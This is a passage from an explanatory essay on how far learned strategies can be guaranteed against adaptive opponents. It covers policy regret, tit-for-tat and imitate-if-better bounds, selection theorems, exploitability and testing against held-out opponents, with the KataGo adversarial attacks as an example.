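After nine rounds, the defended KataGo still lost to a new variation of the attack in Go. It could beat all the attackers from the first eight rounds because its training data included games from every round, so forgetting doesn't explain why the defences failed. An archive can preserve only what was learned from opponents that someone has already found, and nearly all of those attackers had used some version of the same ring.

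Generated environments have a similar limit. COvolve's language model had to build environments from approved functions, which ensured that every environment was solvable. A danger that those functions can't produce will never influence selection, however many rounds the process runs.

The mixture also loses its protection if an opponent can tell which policy is in use. COvolve picks a policy at random at the start of each attempt and keeps it until the end. In the example above, suppose an opponent recognises the policy from its first few moves and can then choose the environment. It will choose the new environment against policy A and the old one against policy B. The mixture's success rate then falls from 63% to 32%, below the 40% that policy B alone guarantees.

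## What can be guaranteed or measured before the environment changes?

Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma will meet one of two opponents, both of whom cooperate in the first round. After that, one opponent cooperates forever if the player's first move was to cooperate, and otherwise defects forever. The other cooperates forever only if the player began by defecting. The player can't tell them apart in the first round, yet its move in that round determines whether the opponent cooperates from then on.

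After a successful first move, the player does best to defect, because the opponent will now cooperate whatever happens. With the usual payoffs and ten rounds on average, the player can earn at most these totals:

| Player's first move | Opponent who rewards cooperation | Opponent who rewards defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 14 | 50 |

No rule can earn the best total against both opponents, 48 against one and 50 against the other. A player who cooperates on the first move with a probability of about 47% falls 18 points short of the best total on average against either opponent. Any other probability increases the shortfall against one of them. The shortfall is larger in a longer game.

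*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves a general version of this limit. It measures policy regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action from the start, allowing for the opponent's reactions to that action. For every learner, there is an opponent against whom policy regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. The opponent picks an action the learner sometimes plays first and, if the learner opens with it, punishes the learner in every later round. Ordinary regret, which treats the opponent's moves as fixed, is zero in this case because the learner's later choices make no difference.

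In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) similarly concluded that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with a partner unless we make restrictive assumptions about how the partner adapts. A guarantee therefore has to restrict the environments it covers or promise less than the best possible result.

### Opponents with short memories

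One restriction is to assume that the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can then achieve low policy regret by playing in blocks. The learner repeats one action for a whole block of rounds, then gives the block's average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as if it were the payoff from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent's reactions depend only on the repeated action, so the average mostly reflects how the opponent responds to that action.

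This solves a problem from the section on learners, where an ordinary no-regret learner never discovered that tit-for-tat rewards cooperation. With blocks of 100 rounds, cooperating against tit-for-tat earns at least 2.97 points per round and defecting earns at most 1.04, so the learner will come to cooperate.

The method is slow, however. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the underlying algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, blocks of length τ limit total policy regret over T rounds to

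τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the loss from learning from fewer, longer rounds, and the second is the loss from the opponent's delayed reactions. Suppose that R(J) is the square root of J and that the opponent remembers one action. In a game of 1,000 rounds, blocks of 10 give a limit of 0.21 points per round. Lowering the limit to 0.02 takes a million rounds, in blocks of 100.

The guarantee doesn't cover some familiar opponents. Grudger never cooperates again after a single defection, so a learner that tries one block of defection can't restore cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) adds that an early move can have lasting effects even when every player has a finite memory. For instance, one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players can set off alternating retaliation for the rest of the game.

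Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that can react to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players have little regret by this standard, although under the ordinary measure they would have regret for not defecting. But regret can still grow in proportion to the length of the game unless both the opponents and the comparison strategies have limited memories and the comparison strategies change little over time. One of the algorithms Liu and colleagues propose also requires opponents to change their strategies slowly. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent's behaviour is a fixed response to the learner's last few policies.

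These assumptions are reasonable for an opponent who follows a habit, but much less safe for an optimiser, who can gain by remembering more than the guarantee allows or by changing strategy suddenly.

### Settling for the security level

A player can also settle for a lower payoff that it can guarantee against any opponent, called the security level. In a prisoner's dilemma of average length, always defecting guarantees this level, which is 10 points. But against tit-for-tat it earns only 14, when cooperating would have earned 30.

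Tit-for-tat guarantees at least 9 points, 1 less than the security level. An opponent can leave a tit-for-tat player with nothing in the first round by defecting, but to do this again, the opponent must first cooperate while the player defects, which gives the player 5 points. If every opponent plays either tit-for-tat or always defect, tit-for-tat scores more on average than always defect once more than one opponent in 17 plays tit-for-tat.

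In other games, even a small price can be enough for selection to eliminate the safer rule, as in Germano's examples.

### How far tit-for-tat can fall behind

Tit-for-tat also limits how far its user can fall behind the opponent. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, considered an opponent who knows the rule, never makes mistakes and can plan indefinitely far ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, even this opponent can finish at most T − S = 5 points ahead in total.

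This follows from giving defection a score of 5 and cooperation a score of 0. In each round, the opponent's lead grows by the score of its own action minus the score of the user's action. Since tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous action, the score of each opponent action is added in one round and subtracted in the next. Over all rounds, the total is therefore the score of the opponent's last action minus the score of the user's first action, which is at most 5.

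The argument works for any game in which each action can have a fixed score of this kind. Duersch and colleagues prove that these are the only symmetric two-player games in which the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in one round. These games include every symmetric game with two actions, as well as standard economic models of competing firms and public goods.

The proof assumes that the user copies without error. Each time the user cooperates by mistake after a defection, the limit rises by 5 points. If the user makes this mistake once every 100 rounds, an opponent who always defects will be about 55 points ahead after 1,000 rounds.

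A limit on the opponent's lead also doesn't limit the user's loss. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Duersch and colleagues give each driver 3 points if both swerve and none if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 4. A player can guarantee 1 point per round by always swerving. But if the opponent always goes straight, a tit-for-tat player will soon go straight too, and both will then earn nothing. The opponent is never more than 3 points ahead, yet the tit-for-tat player loses another point each round compared with always swerving. An opponent who cares about its own payoff has no reason to keep going straight, but a spiteful one might.

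### Imitating whoever does better

A player can also use imitate-if-better, the copying protocol from the convergence section, against a single opponent. The player copies the opponent's last action if it earned more than the player's own, and otherwise repeats its own. Duersch and colleagues became interested in this rule after an experiment in which people played a market game against several computer programs. They report in a 2010 working paper that people easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

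The published version, *Unbeatable imitation* (2012), covers symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions. It shows that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over an imitator if and only if the game contains a set of actions like rock, paper and scissors, in which each action earns less than some other action in the set when the two are played against each other.

If the game contains such a set, the opponent can always play the action that beats the imitator's current one. The imitator copies it, and the opponent then plays the action that beats the copied one. The other half of the proof uses the fact that an imitator changes its action only after losing to the new one. If the opponent's lead grows without limit, the imitator must eventually return to an action it has already used, because there are only finitely many. The actions in that cycle form a set of the required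 kind.

In the traveller's dilemma from the convergence section, players name numbers from 2 to 100, and the lower number always wins by 4 points. No number in a set beats the smallest one, so the game has no rock-paper-scissors set and the opponent's lead must have a limit.

That limit is quite high. If the imitator starts at 100, the opponent can name 99, then 98, and so on down to 2, winning by 4 points each time and finishing 392 points ahead. The imitator then names 2 forever. There is no limit to how far tit-for-tat can fall behind in this game, because it also copies higher numbers. The opponent can repeat 99, 98, 100, winning twice and losing once in every three rounds.

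| Game | Largest possible lead over tit-for-tat | Largest possible lead over imitate-if-better |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Unlimited | 392 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The opponent's payoff falls as well. Two players who both name 100 earn 100 each, but after the opponent has led the imitator down to 2, both earn 2 per round. In a long game, an opponent who wants to maximise its own payoff does better by naming 100 until near the end. Imitation is therefore safe from this opponent mainly because the two players' interests coincide.

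In the prisoner's dilemma, imitate-if-better also never returns to cooperation once it has copied a defection, because a defector never earns less than the other player. If both players had been cooperating, one accidental defection by the opponent therefore lowers both players' payoffs by 2 points per round for the rest of the game.

Small changes to the rule or the game can remove the guarantee. In *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), Duersch and colleagues consider two firms that sell the same product, with customers buying from the cheaper one. When both firms price at cost, neither makes a profit. If the opponent then raises its price, it sells nothing, so both profits stay at zero. An imitator that keeps its own price after a tie is safe, but one that copies the opponent after a tie will raise its price too. The opponent can then undercut it repeatedly until the price is back at cost,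 and start again.

Tsakas (2014), in *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs*, shows that random variation in payoffs can have the same effect. In his example, players choose between L, M and H. Without random variation, H beats L by 2 points and every other pair ties. The opponent can win once, after which the imitator copies H and stays there. Tsakas then adds tiny random amounts to some of the payoffs, so that M sometimes beats H, and L sometimes beats M. The opponent can now lead the imitator in a circle:

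1. The opponent plays M against H until chance puts it ahead and the imitator copies M. This takes three rounds on average.
2. It plays L against M until the imitator copies L, which takes one and a half rounds on average.
3. It plays H against L and wins 2 points.

The small gains and losses in the first two steps cancel out on average, so the opponent gains 2 points every five and a half rounds, or 4/11 of a point per round. The rate is the same however small the random amounts are, but falls to zero if they disappear.

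An imitator that ignored tiny differences would be safe in this example. But an opponent could then beat it in every round by slightly less than the amount it ignores, without being copied, if the game allowed a margin that small.

### What success across many environments implies

These guarantees require knowing the rule and the structure of the game. Another approach is to work out what an agent must contain if it succeeds in many different environments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) builds on work by John Wentworth and calls such results selection theorems. If an agent needs an accurate model of its surroundings to do well, then selecting for performance also selects for such a model.

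Nayebi contrasts his results with those of Richens and Everitt, who assumed that an agent does nearly as well as possible on every task in a family and doesn't choose at random. Under these conditions, a researcher can work out from the agent's choices roughly what it expects its actions to cause. Nayebi allows random choices and assumes only that the agent does well on average.

Nayebi's proof treats tasks as bets. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must bet on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. An agent that always makes the better bet chooses "more than k" for k = 0 to 6, which is seven of the eleven possible values of k. Nayebi's formula estimates the probability from this count, so the agent never has to state it. Subtracting a half from seven and dividing by the ten presses gives 0.65, compared with the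 true probability of 0.7. With 1,000 presses, the estimate would be 0.6995.

If the agent sometimes bets badly, the estimate gets worse. Let d be the average share of the best achievable success rate that it loses. One version of Nayebi's theorem limits the average error in the estimated probabilities to about

1.73/√n + 1.5d

where n is the number of attempts in each bet. With 10,000 attempts and an average loss of 1%, the limit is about 0.03.

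The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and reach any other, and that the effects of actions never change. An opponent who changes strategy violates the last condition. Nayebi also has results for agents that can't see the full state. These agents must remember whatever they need to make good predictions, which could include the kind of opponent they face, but only if the difference between opponents matters in a substantial share of the tests.

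An agent with a low average loss can still make a disastrous mistake. Imagine an environment with ten states and ten actions, where each action in each state always leads to the same next state. An agent has the wrong next state for one action in one state and is right about everything else, so it is wrong about only two of the 1,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If it doesn't need that action for its other tasks, its average loss is about 0.2%. But if an opponent can bring about that state, the agent will misjudge the action there every time.

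Richens and Everitt's stronger assumption would rule out this agent, because it fails completely at some of the tasks. But confirming that an agent does well at every task means testing it on all of them or proving something about them, which is the difficulty we started with. Both kinds of theorem also show only that success requires knowledge of the environment, and an agent can know exactly how its environment works and still follow a rule that an opponent can exploit.

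### Estimating exploitability

When no theorem applies, researchers can search for an opponent strategy that exploits the rule. In a zero-sum game, a rule's exploitability is the difference between the most a player could guarantee itself and what the rule earns against an opponent's best reply. In other games, researchers can still measure what the best reply earns and what the rule's user earns against it.

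For a simple rule, we can calculate the best reply exactly. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can be in three situations. The table shows the expected total for an opponent in each situation if it plays as well as possible from then on.

| Opponent's most recent defections in a row | If it cooperates now | If it defects now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 40.5 |
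| One | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| Two or more | 36.5 | 33.8 |

The best reply to tit-for-two-tats is to defect after cooperating and cooperate after defecting. The alternating opponent described earlier does this, and the table proves that no opponent can earn more than its 40.5 points.

A less thorough search could easily miss it. For example, an attacker that tried only constant moves would earn 30 points by always cooperating and 17.6 by always defecting, which might suggest that the rule has no weakness. In general, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a rule is, because a better attack may exist.

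More test games don't solve this problem. If an attacker loses all 1,000 games, we can be 95% confident that its chance of winning a game is below 0.3%, but that bound applies only to this attacker. The patched KataGo, for example, beat one attacker every time and was still vulnerable to the next.

### Held-out opponents and average scores

DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, made testing with held-out opponents a standard method for groups of learning agents. Researchers train their agents in a simulated game, then place them among unfamiliar players and measure the trained agents' average reward. The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to agents built from language models, and Li and colleagues applied it to their capture-the-flag programs in 2026.

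Such tests cover only the kinds of opponents that someone included. If 1% of potential opponents can exploit a rule, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A larger sample won't help if the test's designers never thought of that kind of opponent.

Even when the test includes the dangerous opponent, a rule that does badly against it can still have a high average score. Suppose 90% of the test opponents play tit-for-tat, 9% play suspicious tit-for-tat (which defects first and then copies the other player's previous move), and 1% alternate between defecting and cooperating.

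| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's score | Tit-for-two-tats' score |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (90%) | 30 | 30 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat (9%) | 23.7 | 27 |
| Alternating opponent (1%) | 23.7 | 14.2 |
| Average | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Lowest score | 23.7 | 14.2 |

Tit-for-two-tats has the higher average, although the alternating opponent can exploit it badly. If people choose their rules by average score, they will switch to tit-for-two-tats. Alternating then becomes more profitable and is likely to spread. Once alternating opponents exceed about 3% of the population, while suspicious players remain at 9%, tit-for-two-tats has the lower average.

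In *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, Gluck, McNamara and colleagues (2012) argue that whether the average or the worst case matters depends on the problem. They imagine an animal whose way of searching for food is the best possible in one environment but fails catastrophically in a slightly different one. Another way of searching gives steadier results but does worse in some environments. Which is better depends on which environments occur and how much harm a failure does.

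The average is most misleading when a single failure is permanent. Suppose a family of animals using one rule doubles each generation, but has a 10% chance each time of meeting a predator that kills them all. A family using another rule avoids the predator and grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. After 20 generations, the risky rule leaves an average of about 127,000 descendants per founder and the safe rule about 3,300, but 88% of families using the risky rule have died out.
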